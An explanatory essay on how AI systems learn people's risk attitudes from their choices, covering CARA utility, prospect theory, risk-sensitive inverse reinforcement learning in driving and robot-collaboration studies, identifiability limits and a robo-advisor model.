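# How AI systems in shared decision settings learn risk attitudes from observed human choices

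## What a risk attitude is and how one agent can learn it from another

People now make many decisions jointly with AI systems. The system proposes an investment, a route or a booking, and the person accepts, changes or rejects it. A system that tracks these responses can estimate how much risk the person will bear and adjust its own behaviour accordingly. Economists have estimated people's risk attitudes for decades, mostly using lotteries. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have taken up the problem more recently, and they also have to consider something economists seldom did, which is whether and how learning another's risk attitude changes the learner's own caution.

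*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes Kate, who is choosing between a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. She values the first more than twice as much as the second and thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting in. Suppose her AI assistant multiplies value by probability. It recommends the fashionable restaurant, because a 50% chance of something worth more than twice as much has the higher expected value. Kate says no and books the mediocre one. The assistant then has to work out what to learn from her choice.

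It could conclude that she likes the food less than it had thought, or that she expects a longer queue. For Kate both conclusions would be wrong. Nate, in the same example, shares her tastes and her estimate of the odds, and he takes his chances. What separates the two is their risk attitude: how an agent trades expected gain against uncertainty, given what it values and what it believes. The distinction starts to matter when circumstances change. If the fashionable restaurant begins to take reservations, Kate will book it. Clatterbuck and colleagues add a third diner, Tate, who dislikes the food there and does not mind risk, and Tate will still stay away. An assistant that had put Kate's refusal down to taste would treat her like Tate and get her next dinner wrong. (She may also have refused because she distrusts the assistant, which is a separate difficulty.)

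### Putting a number on caution

An average payoff cannot represent a risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two bets on a fair coin. One pays 10 on heads and costs 1 on tails; the other pays 1,000,010 on heads and costs 1,000,001 on tails. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but almost nobody would consider them equivalent.

In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, an agent assigns a utility to each amount of money, weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If the utility curve flattens as the amounts grow, so that the second $50 adds less than the first, the agent is risk-averse and will prefer some sure amounts to gambles with a higher expected value. A straight line makes the agent risk-neutral, and a curve that steepens makes it risk-seeking.

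The curve is ambiguous, though. It may flatten because extra money is less useful to the agent, or because the agent dislikes uncertainty itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep utility and risk attitude separate because a single curve cannot show what Kate shares with Nate but not with Tate. The single curve is still the usual tool for choices about money, and it is good enough to show how learning from choices works.

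The most convenient measure of caution is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as a given gamble. To calculate one, an economist needs a particular curve. A common choice is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(x) = −exp(−αx)

Here x is an amount of money and α, the CARA coefficient, is the single number that sets the degree of risk aversion. A larger α means a more cautious agent, and as α approaches zero the agent becomes risk neutral. For a gamble X the certainty equivalent is

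CE(X) = −(1/α) · ln E[exp(−αX)]

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, with α = 0.01 per dollar. If the flip pays nothing, exp(−αX) is 1. If it pays $100, exp(−αX) is about 0.368. The average is 0.684, its natural logarithm is about −0.38, and multiplying by −100 gives a certainty equivalent of about $38. The flip has an expected value of $50, so this agent would give up $12 of expected gain to be rid of the uncertainty. It takes a sure $39 over the flip and takes the flip over a sure $37.

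The CARA coefficient depends on the unit of money, and a value that looks moderate for stakes of $100 becomes extreme for large ones. With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of winning $1 million is worth only about $69 to the agent. CARA is "constant" in that the agent's existing wealth does not affect its choices. Dhoot and colleagues count this as an advantage, because whoever trains the agent does not need to know what else it owns. People probably do not behave this way. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) expect most people to take a risky option more readily when they already have €1,000 than when they have nothing, a pattern economists call decreasing risk aversion.

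### From choices to a coefficient

An observer can also run the calculation backwards to estimate a person's α from her choices. Suppose the observer offers her a sure $40 or the coin flip on $100, and she takes the $40. Her certainty equivalent for the flip must then be below $40, which under CARA means α is above about 0.008. The observer then offers a sure $30 against the same flip, and she takes the flip. Her certainty equivalent is above $30, so α is below about 0.018. The observer would next offer a sure $35, which splits this fairly narrow range at about 0.013.

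A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices in this way, without asking the person to describe it. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students compare each gamble with seven sure amounts, then with seven more, closely spaced around the point where the student had switched. They calculated the student's certainty equivalent as the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest the student rejected, so students never had to name a figure.

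The bounds on α are only as reliable as two assumptions. The first is that the person chooses without error, but when Tversky and Kahneman gave the same students the same gambles on different days, the two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. The second is that CARA, or any smooth curve over money, describes the person's choices at all.

### Prospect theory

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) gave the best-known reason to doubt the second assumption. In this account, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually their present position, and give little thought to their final total wealth. They weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. They also give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little.

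The 1992 version puts this into formulas. For a gain or loss x, measured from the reference point, the value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

and the weighting function for a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The numbers are medians over the 25 students. For a gamble with one prize, the prospect's worth is w(p) times v(x). When a gamble has several possible gains, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities (the chance of winning at least this much) and takes differences.

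For the coin flip on $100, the formula turns the probability of 0.5 into a weight of about 0.42 and the $100 into a value of about 57.5. Their product corresponds to a sure gain of about $37, close to the students' median answer of $36. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would answer $38, so this gamble alone can't distinguish the two models. If the chance of winning falls to 5%, the expected value is $5, and no risk-averse CARA agent will pay more than that. Prospect theory gives the 5% chance a weight of about 0.13, which makes the gamble worth roughly $10. The students' median was $14, which means they were risk seeking on the long shot even though they had been cautious about the coin flip.

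For losses, the CARA estimate is wrong in the other direction. A median certainty equivalent of $36 for the coin flip implies an α of about 0.012. A CARA agent with that coefficient would refuse an even chance of losing $100 however large the possible gain. The students' median demand for taking that risk was a possible gain of $202. Fitting α to that answer gives about 0.005, less than half the first estimate. An assistant that learned a person's α from gambles over gains could therefore be badly wrong about decisions in which the person might lose money, even if it interpreted every observed choice correctly.

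This evidence does not show that prospect theory is the right model for a learning system to assume. The experiment was small, and the students received a flat fee whatever they chose. Clatterbuck and colleagues review the later evidence and find no agreement among behavioural economists about which theory describes people best. The best-fitting theory seems to vary between people, and for the same person over time. They advise against treating any of the formal theories as ground truth. Their advice seems fair, but a system that assumes no theory needs more data, and a person sharing a decision provides few choices to learn from.

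### What the system gets to see

People making shared decisions rarely choose from a list of lotteries, so the system has to learn their risk attitude from whatever they do. Some kinds of behaviour narrow down that attitude more than others. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options and map each option to robot behaviours. The person often never sees this set, so the system has to assume one.

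| Signal | What the person does | What the system compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task herself | Every other way she could have performed it |
| Solicited choice | Picks from options the system presents | The options she passed over |
| Intervention | Takes over from, or corrects, a system already acting | What the system was about to do |
| Refusal | Declines a recommendation | The recommendation, as she understood it |
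| Rating | Approves or disapproves of what the system did | Some other behaviour she had expected |

The off switch is a simple example of intervention. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between the robot carrying on as planned and the robot stopping at its current point and staying still. A person who presses the switch prefers the second. The system can also learn from a person who watches and leaves the switch alone, because that is a choice too. Refusals are not among the cases they list, but they can be treated the same way, except that the system also needs to know what the person acted on instead, if anything.

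How much the system infers from a person's action depends on what it assumes she could have done instead. When someone pushes a robot arm aside, Jeon and colleagues can treat the push as the best of all the pushes she might have given, or only as an improvement on the robot's original path. The first interpretation supports a much stronger conclusion from the same movement. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) takes a similar approach for robots that people guide by hand. Its learning method scores the person's input above nearby alternatives because it assumes the input is an intentional improvement. Estimates of caution depend heavily on this assumption, since a driver who grabs the wheel because a noise startled her has not revealed what level of risk she accepts.

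To allow for mistakes, Jeon and colleagues assume that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. The probability of choosing an option c from a set C is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c leads to, the sum runs over all the options c′ in the set, and β says how reliably the person picks the better option. With a very large β the formula turns back into the hard bounds of the previous example. With a moderate one, each choice shifts the odds between hypotheses. Let the certainty equivalent stand in for the reward and set β, purely for illustration, at 0.5 per dollar. A risk-neutral person would then take the sure $40 over the coin flip less than 1% of the time, a person with α = 0.01 about 73% of the time, and a person with α = 0.018 about 99% of the time. Seeing someone take the $40 nearly rules out risk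 neutrality. It does very little to separate mild caution from strong caution, and the system needs further choices for that.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that studies how to infer, from demonstrations, the goals, costs or risk attitude that would explain a person's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer specifies a reward and the system works out how to behave to collect it. The inverse method needs an assumption about how a person with given goals would act, and Lazzati and Metelli point out that most versions assume she maximises expected total reward, in other words, that she is risk neutral. If she is in fact cautious, the algorithm can account for her caution only by changing the reward it infers, and that reward then misrepresents what she wants. This is the same mistake as in the example of Kate and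 the restaurant.

Lazzati and Metelli therefore describe the person with two functions, a reward r that represents the task and a utility U that represents the risk attitude. The person acts to maximise the expected value of U(total reward). The person is risk neutral if U is a straight line, as in the older model, and risk averse if U flattens as the total reward grows. Lazzati and Metelli assume the reward is known and try to recover only U. They show that if nothing in the task depends on chance, U does not affect the best course of action, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. Even when chance plays a part, several utilities usually fit the same behaviour, though demonstrations from several environments narrow the set. Other researchers replace the utility curve with a coherent risk measure, a rule that scores an uncertain cost with extra weight on its bad outcomes.

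### Inferring, acting for someone, and adopting

The assistant can estimate Kate's caution accurately without changing its own conduct. Inferring a risk attitude means estimating another agent's attitude from its behaviour, and a system can do that for purposes other than imitation. A self-driving car, for example, may estimate how cautious the next driver is in order to merge ahead of her. The natural test of the assistant's estimate is whether the assistant can predict what Kate will choose next.

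The assistant goes a step further when it acts on Kate's attitude for her. It books the reliable restaurant for Kate and the other one for Nate on the same evening, because that is what each of them would choose. A researcher can check this by comparing the system's choices for people with different attitudes.

Adopting a risk attitude goes further. The system makes its own choices with an attitude it learned from someone else, including choices in which Kate has no part. To test for this, researchers can give the system choices that don't involve Kate and compare its risk attitude before and after it learned from her. They need the earlier measurement because some systems already have a risk attitude. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six language models three tasks: steering a drone, sorting patients by urgency and allocating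 an investment. In each trial, a model first reported how risky the situation was and then chose an action on a scale from cautious to aggressive. Comparing the two answers allowed the researchers to distinguish a model that overlooks danger from one that recognizes it and goes ahead anyway. Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution on all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

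A ranking of five models is weak evidence for the "risk personalities" that Sun and colleagues describe, and the measure relies on the models' own reports of perceived risk. The ranking does show, however, that a cautious choice by a language model is not by itself evidence that the model learned caution from anyone.

A system that adopts a risk attitude may not apply it when acting for other people. Dhoot and colleagues trained four language models to be risk averse about resources under their own control. In the two models where the training worked best, both from Google's Gemma family, the caution carried over strongly to decisions about computing time but only weakly to decisions about a user's money. Which attitude a system should have when it acts for someone is a separate, ethical question.

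### Where the learning is kept

Whether a learned risk attitude lasts depends on where the system stores it. The simplest place is an explicit parameter, such as an α in Kate's user profile. It persists until someone overwrites it, and Kate or an auditor can look it up and correct it. However, it affects only the decisions made by programs that read it. An assistant could store a perfect estimate of Kate's caution and still book restaurants with a procedure that never uses it.

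A developer or user can give a language model a risk attitude through the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. The prompt might include an instruction to be careful, a record of Kate's past choices, or a persona (a description of the kind of agent the model should act as). Dhoot and colleagues found that all four of their models became markedly more risk averse when the prompt contained a first-person description of a risk-averse agent. But the prompt doesn't change the model itself, so the caution disappears without that text.

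The last place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Dhoot and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. They used one copy of each model, with the description in its prompt, as a teacher, and trained a second copy to answer similarly without the description. The Gemma models came close to their teachers. Alibaba's Qwen models improved much less, although they had followed the prompted description just as readily. How readily a model acts cautious when prompted is therefore a poor guide to how easily training will make it cautious. Because the attitude came from a written description rather than anyone's observed choices, the experiment tests whether weights can store a risk attitude, but not whether training on a record of human decisions would have the same effect.

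Caution stored in a model's weights remains after a conversation ends or a prompt is removed, but this also makes it hard to limit to one user. If a developer fine-tunes a shared model on Kate's choices, the model changes for Nate too, and neither of them can open a profile to see what it has learned.

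## Driving games in which a machine infers how cautious a person is

A driver following another car keeps adjusting the gap as the traffic changes. Each adjustment balances keeping up against the risk of a collision, so a few minutes of driving provide far more evidence about her caution than a few restaurant bookings do. The evidence is also harder to interpret, because she is not told the probabilities, the outcomes are not sums of money, and she has to act several times before the result of any one action is clear.

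Between 2017 and 2021, robotics researchers tried two ways to model how cautious a driver is. Some described a cautious driver as someone who plans using pessimistic probabilities, while others used prospect theory from economics. Both groups wanted machines to predict people better, and neither tested whether the machine's own risk attitude changed.

### Caution as pessimism about probabilities

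Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, set out to replace the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning that people are risk neutral. Their method, risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, estimates a person's risk measure as well as her costs. A risk measure is the rule she uses to turn an uncertain cost into a single number that she can compare with others. For example, she might use the average cost or the highest possible cost.

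Singh and colleagues assume that the person uses a coherent risk measure, which is one that meets four conditions from financial mathematics. If one action never costs more than another, whatever happens, the rule can't rate it as riskier. Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the risk by exactly that amount. Doubling every cost doubles the risk. And the risk of two uncertain costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying never counts against anyone. Every rule that meets these conditions has the form

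ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z]

Here Z is the uncertain cost, P is a set of probability distributions called the person's risk envelope, and E_q[Z] is what the average cost would be if q were the true distribution. The person acts as if she had worked out the average cost under each distribution in P and planned for the highest. She is risk neutral if P contains only the true distribution, and she plans only for the worst outcome if P contains every distribution.

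Suppose the car ahead brakes with probability 0.3 and otherwise keeps its speed. The driver behind would like a gap of two car lengths if the leader keeps its speed and six if it brakes. Let the cost of a gap g be (g − 2)² if the leader keeps its speed and 20 + (g − 6)² if it brakes, where the 20 represents the trouble that braking causes at any distance. At a gap of four car lengths, the cost is 4 if the leader keeps its speed and 24 if it brakes, so the expected cost is 10.

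Conditional value at risk, the best-known coherent risk measure, averages over only the worst cases, and the analyst chooses what share of cases to count. The worst 30% are all cases of braking, so their average cost is 24. The worst 60% are half braking and half not, which gives 14. Counting all cases gives the ordinary average of 10. A driver who considers only the worst 60% therefore acts as though the leader would brake half the time, and her envelope contains every braking probability from 0 to 0.5. The method of Singh and colleagues estimates the envelope directly, so it does not assume this or any other formula.

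One attraction of coherent risk measures is that a person's degree of caution does not depend on the size of the stakes. The CARA coefficient worked poorly for large stakes, and Singh and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin showing that this problem is general in expected utility theory, where slight caution over moderate stakes implies extreme caution over large ones.

An envelope can also represent a dislike of unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People offered $10 for drawing a red ball prefer the first urn. They still prefer it when the prize is for black instead, although no single guess about the second urn's mix could justify both choices. An envelope that covers every possible mix can justify both, because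 whichever colour wins, the worst case for the second urn is that it contains no winning balls, while the first urn is worth $5 on average.

The same flexibility creates a problem, because the envelope does not separate a person's risk attitude from her beliefs. A risk-neutral driver who wrongly thinks that the leader brakes half the time leaves the same gap as the cautious driver in the example. The difference may not matter if a system has to predict only a driver's next gap, but it would matter a great deal if someone showed her the true braking rate, because the mistaken driver should then move closer to the leader and the cautious one should keep the same gap.

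### What one observed gap rules out

Suppose a system that observes the driver has her cost function but not her envelope. If she plans for a braking probability of q, the gap with the lowest expected cost is 2 + 4q car lengths. A risk-neutral driver, who plans for the true probability of 0.3, leaves 3.2 car lengths, but the system observes this driver leaving four. Braking is the higher-cost outcome at every gap she would consider, so she must be planning for the highest braking probability in her envelope. Solving 2 + 4q = 4 gives a probability of 0.5. Had her envelope included 0.6, she would have left 4.4 car lengths, so this one action rules out every probability above 0.5.

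The system cannot learn the lower end of the envelope from the gap a driver leaves. A driver who is sure that the leader brakes half the time leaves the same gap as one who considers any probability of braking from 0 to 0.5 plausible. To tell them apart, the system needs a situation in which the driver is worse off if the leader does not brake.

The general algorithm works the same way with more outcomes. It begins with every possible distribution and solves a linear program for each action it observes. A linear program is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly. Here, it finds the highest expected cost of the observed action among the distributions under which that action would have been the best choice. In the example, q = 0.5 is the only such distribution, and the expected cost is 14. The algorithm then discards every distribution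 under which the action's expected cost is higher than that. With three outcomes, the possible distributions form a triangle, and each observed action can remove a piece of it along a straight line. As long as the person chose optimally, the remaining set always contains her true envelope.

In a simulation with three outcomes, Singh and colleagues found that the remaining region closely matched the true envelope after about 20 observed situations. They also proved that the system's predictions become exact with unlimited demonstrations and costs of a suitable curved shape. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the region shrinks to the true envelope, since it may stay larger if the extra part never affects what the person does.

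This procedure doesn't work for real driving, where one decision leads into the next. The linear program requires the driver's response to every manoeuvre the leader might have made, but the data include only her response to the one that happened. Singh and colleagues instead use maximum likelihood, searching for the envelope and cost weights that make the observed driving most probable. They fix the directions of the envelope's flat faces in advance and let the search move each face inwards or outwards. They allow for mistakes in the same way as Jeon and colleagues, but their estimate is no longer guaranteed to contain the true envelope.

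### Ten people behind an erratic driver

Singh and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each of ten participants followed a car that they knew had an erratic driver. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated, slowed down or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Participants had to follow as closely as they could while staying behind the car and avoiding a collision. They knew the four manoeuvres, how often a new one would come and that the leader did not react to them, but nobody told them the probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to provide training data and another for test data.

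In the model, each driver planned two of the leader's manoeuvres ahead, with a "prepare" phase before each one and a "react" phase after it. Drivers were penalised for getting too close, falling too far behind and changing acceleration abruptly, among other things. The rival model had the same penalties and planning horizon, but its drivers minimised their average penalty under the leader's true probabilities. Singh and colleagues fitted both models to the training minute and compared their errors on 51 short segments of the test drive.

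The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap between the cars better for all ten people. It reduced the error by 2.6% to 22.0%, with an average of about 10.6%. The three participants whom Singh and colleagues describe in detail differed widely.

| Participant | Inferred envelope | Reduction in error, gap | Reduction in error, relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Probability of the leader slowing between about 0.5 and 0.85 | 22.0% | 23.1% |
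| 5 | Very low probability of slowing, wide range for accelerating | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | No clear bias | 2.6% | −0.3% |

Participant 2 kept about six car lengths back, and participant 4 kept about three. Risk neutrality is a special case of the larger model, so the two models should make nearly the same predictions for a nearly risk-neutral driver. It is reassuring that the larger model's gain for participant 4 was small, as this would predict.

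The timing of the errors is more informative than the averages. When participant 2 came within about four car lengths of the leader, the risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 0.89 to braking, which she did. The risk-neutral model spread its probability widely and put more of it on movements that would have closed the gap further. The risk-neutral model did noticeably better at four moments, mostly when the cars were five or six lengths apart. At those moments, the risk-sensitive model predicted that she would brake earlier or accelerate more gently than she did. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a minute of driving had left the envelope too wide on the side of the leader slowing down. For a car sharing the road with her, an error at six car lengths is clearly preferable to one at three.

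Singh and colleagues argue that a change in the costs alone could not have explained the caution. For participant 2, the two models arrived at fairly similar cost weights, but their predictions still differed a lot. This is decent evidence that reweighting these particular costs is not enough, but the researchers chose the costs by hand, and a different set might have done better.

The results are encouraging for a first test, but ten people is a small sample. The risk-sensitive model also had more freedom to fit each of them, although scoring it on a separate drive limits that advantage. A larger worry is that the risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, which no participant knew. The risk-sensitive model would also have fitted a risk-neutral driver better if that driver was mistaken about the leader, so some of its advantage may come from people's wrong guesses. The results for Participant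 5 add to this worry. This person often braked in advance to keep a safe distance, yet the fitted envelope implies that they hardly expected the leader to slow down and were unsure whether it would accelerate. It isn't obvious why that uncertainty would make someone brake, so the envelope may be a useful summary of the driving without describing what the driver thought.

### Letting the leading car choose its manoeuvres

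Much of what a system observes is redundant. Once it has ruled out the high braking probabilities, another ordinary braking manoeuvre may rule out nothing more. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put the learning system in the leading car, where it can choose the manoeuvres the person must respond to. This is a form of active querying, in which the learner chooses the situations it learns from.

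Before each manoeuvre, the system simulates a range of possible responses from the person. For each response, it works out the direction of the resulting cut and compares it with the directions of earlier cuts. It is more likely to choose manoeuvres that it expects to produce cuts in new directions. This takes little computation because the system can find a cut's direction without solving the linear program.

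In simulations with six randomly generated tasks and artificial experts, this approach reached accurate predictions sooner than random manoeuvres did, and its results varied less from run to run. The evidence from people is much thinner. Chen and colleagues had participants follow a car in a driving simulator, but they drew the lead car's manoeuvres from a fixed distribution throughout. They checked afterwards whether their scheme would have favoured the manoeuvres that turned out to be informative. One risk-seeking participant revealed the most by keeping up speed while closing in on the lead car, and the scheme would have given some preference to the manoeuvre that followed. The researchers did not compare active with passive learning on human drivers, because people tend to change their driving style between sessions, which makes repeated runs hard to compare.

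Chen and colleagues assume that a driver's envelope stays fixed, but they acknowledge that people adjust their expectations to what they have seen. If the leader brakes more often to learn about the driver, she will come to expect it, and a sensible driver will drop back. The system could then record this caution as her risk attitude, even though its own braking caused it.

### Predicting a partner at a yellow light

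Singh and colleagues represent all departures from risk neutrality as changes to the probabilities of outcomes. Prospect theory also changes the values of the outcomes, and Kwon, Biyik and colleagues used it to model a robot's human partner in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. Their main example is a self-driving car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, while a human driver approaches from the other side on a yellow light. The car can turn if she stops, but they collide if it turns while she tries to make the light.

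The usual model in robotics assumes that a person is noisily rational, meaning that they choose an action more often the higher its expected reward. With two actions, this model can never give the one with the lower expected reward a probability above one half, whatever the noise level. If most people choose that action, the model's closest possible prediction is an even split. The model of Kwon and colleagues keeps the same noisy choice but first transforms the rewards and probabilities using curves from prospect theory, with parameters fitted to data. It can therefore give either action a probability above one half.

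To compare the models, Kwon and colleagues surveyed 30 people online. Respondents imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and lead to a separate fine. The light had either a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red, and the researchers set the amounts so that stopping was better on average at 95% and accelerating was better at 5%. Some questions had an eight-second limit. Some gave the probability as a number, while others reported what had happened to earlier drivers (19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated had met a red light).

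Between 55% and 80% of respondents stopped in each of these conditions. At 95%, the two models predicted the split about equally well. At 5%, where most people gave up expected money to be safe, the prospect-theory model's prediction was much closer. It matched their answers by exaggerating the chance of a red light and shrinking the reward for getting through. When one action was far better than the other, respondents chose it 93% of the time, so people seem to depart from expected value mainly when the options are close.

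This study is weaker than its statistics suggest. Participants answered survey questions instead of driving, and both models were tested on the same pooled answers used to fit them. The significance tests also appear to count 30 sampled sets of model parameters per condition, not 30 people. The survey does show that a majority can prefer the action with the lower expected reward, which is enough to rule out the noisily rational model. However, many other models could have matched a 60–40 split equally well.

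A separate study with 17 people comes closer to a real test, because Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to one maze game and scored them on another that the same people played. The prospect-theory model predicted the second game better overall. In that game, 12 of the 17 chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, although the gamble paid only 1.25 points on average. This matches the preference for unlikely, large gains that Tversky and Kahneman measured. Under their median parameters, the gamble would be worth about as much as a certain 2.5 points.

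### A robot arm that reaches for the right cup

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether better predictions help a robot work with people. A person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower together. A stable tower always stands and earns 20 points. An unstable tower is quicker to build and earns 105 points if it stands, but it collapses 80% of the time, so it earns 21 points on average. The robot must predict which tower the person is trying to build, and if it predicts wrong, it may reach for the cup the person wants.

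Of 50 people who answered online, 84% chose the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten people each practised with the robot ten times and then built one tower with each version. They built the stable tower in 75% of these final trials. The noisily rational model predicted the unstable tower, and the robot using it often got in the way. With the prospect-theory model, the pairs finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance, although the difference in distance was only borderline statistically significant. Participants also felt the task went more efficiently.

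The experiment supports modelling the partner's caution, but it gives weaker support to prospect theory in particular. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the unstable tower would be worth about as much as 23 guaranteed points, and the robot would have predicted that the person would choose the wrong tower. The model succeeded because Kwon and colleagues refitted its parameters to the people in their task. They acknowledge that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce. They also note that the robot must know the rewards and probabilities the person faces, which is easy with cups and point scores but much harder at a junction.

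### Why the robot seems more careful

A car can learn to wait for risk-taking drivers without changing its own attitude to risk. Suppose the car maximises its expected reward, gaining 1 by turning now and losing 100 in a collision. It should turn only if the chance that the oncoming driver runs the light is below about 1%. Learning about drivers changes the car's estimate of that chance but not the 1% threshold. The estimate rises if local drivers rush yellow lights, so the car waits, and falls if they brake early, so the car turns sooner. Cautious drivers can therefore make the car act more boldly, whereas adopting their attitude would make it more cautious.

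Kwon and colleagues distinguish their method from making the robot always act in a risk-averse way. In the cup task, the robot planned for the highest expected reward with both models of the person. It switched to the stable tower because its partner was going there. To test whether the robot had become risk-averse, the researchers would have had to give it a gamble of its own, such as choosing which tower to build alone, both before and after it had learned from people.

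The example also shows that a better forecast is useless when it doesn't change the car's decision. In every condition of the survey, at least a fifth of respondents said they would accelerate, so with the stakes above, a car would wait at that junction whichever model it used.

An engineer could load the envelope that Singh and colleagues estimated for participant 2 into the planner of an automated car, which would then keep its distance as she does. Singh and colleagues present such mimicry as one aim of their method, though they scored only predictions in the driving game. If the car drove this way while carrying her, it would be acting on her attitude for her, but if it continued to do so with nobody on board, it would have adopted the attitude. The estimate would be the same in both cases, so its accuracy can't be used to distinguish them.

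### When several explanations fit the same behaviour

The driver who leaves a gap of four car lengths may be risk neutral rather than cautious. Suppose she knows that the leader brakes 30% of the time, but dislikes being too close when the leader brakes about 2.3 times as much as the system had assumed. Her best gap is then also four. No amount of watching her at that junction will show whether the system is wrong about her risk attitude or about what she values, because both explanations predict exactly the same choices. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability.

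Observing her behind a different leader can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose she knows that this leader brakes 60% of the time. If she has the stronger dislike and is risk neutral, she should leave about 5.1 car lengths. If instead her dislike has its original strength and she plans for the worst 60% of cases, she should leave six, because all of those cases now involve braking.

Singh and colleagues met this problem when they tried to learn costs and the risk envelope together, because the unknown cost weights always appear in their equations multiplied by the unknown probabilities. For single decisions, they estimate the products first and then split them. Since the weights sum to one and so do the probabilities, adding up the products that share a weight gives that weight, and adding up those that share a probability gives that probability. The split is approximate, but the researchers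 suggest that the estimate is probably good if different corners of the estimated region imply nearly the same weights. The estimate was good in a simulation with 200 demonstrations. In the driving game, they had a minute of training data from one kind of traffic and had to estimate the costs and the envelope together by maximum likelihood. That may be enough to predict more driving of the same kind, but it is a much weaker basis for judging how cautious the person is.

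Lazzati and Metelli show that even when a system knows a person's goals, how the environment works and the person's complete behaviour in it, several utility curves usually still fit. For example, if someone prefers a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100, CARA coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02 both explain her choice. If the sure amount drops to $35, she takes the flip under the first coefficient and the money under the second. If the sure amount stays at $40 and the chance of winning rises to 60%, the gamble is worth about $48 to her under the first coefficient and about $37 under the second, so she gambles under the first and takes the $40 under the second.

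Lazzati and Metelli prove that sequential tasks have the same weakness. Two utilities can both explain a person's behaviour perfectly in one environment, yet have no best course of action in common once the rewards or the probabilities change. Problems can arise even when the environment stays the same. A system can imitate the person almost perfectly by the standard of one utility and do clearly worse by the standard of another that fits her equally well, so she may judge an imperfect copy to be a poor one. Two utilities that both fit can also give very different values to some other way of behaving. The proofs establish that such cases exist, but not how common they are. They do mean that a utility that fits closely in one environment is not guaranteed to work in another.

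Demonstrations from several environments help because each environment rules out different utilities. Lazzati and Metelli show that, in principle, only one utility would remain if the system saw everything the person would consider optimal under every possible reward and every possible set of probabilities. No person could demonstrate that much, so in practice more environments only narrow the set of candidates.

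The argument depends on the person having the same utility function in every environment, which is probably its weakest point. To describe the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, for example, an observer would need one CARA coefficient for gambles over gains and a different one for gambles that mixed gains with losses. A system that combined the two environments might find no single utility function that fits both. It would then have to treat one of the choices as a mistake or reject its model of the person.

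Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a short task with money at stake, depending on how much they had already won. Ten of the 15 gave answers that varied with their earlier winnings. The older methods have trouble with this because coherent risk measures and CARA both ignore any fixed amount added to every outcome, such as money already won. When Lazzati and Metelli fitted utilities to the participants' answers, their algorithm worked fastest with very large steps, which they attribute to the large number of utilities that fit behaviour in a single environment. The participants were describing their choices in one small task, so the test gives little evidence about whether a utility learned there would predict what they do in another.

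## A robo-advisor that learns risk aversion by asking the investor to choose

Investing gives a learning system cleaner evidence than driving does. The outcomes are sums of money, the system can describe the options in advance, and the person can choose again every month. A robo-advisor, an automated service that manages a client's investments, needs an estimate of the client's risk aversion before it can pick a portfolio. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) works out how such a service could estimate risk aversion from the client's own portfolio choices, and how often it should ask the client to choose. Its results are theorems and simulations, and no real investors took part.

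In the model, the market is always in one of several states, such as calm or volatile. In each period, the advisor either puts the client's money into one of a fixed list of portfolios or asks her to pick one to hold for that period. Asking gives the advisor information, but the client has to spend time studying the market, and κ is the value of that time. Her trades are too small to affect the market, so the advisor's decision today affects later periods only through what the advisor learns from it.

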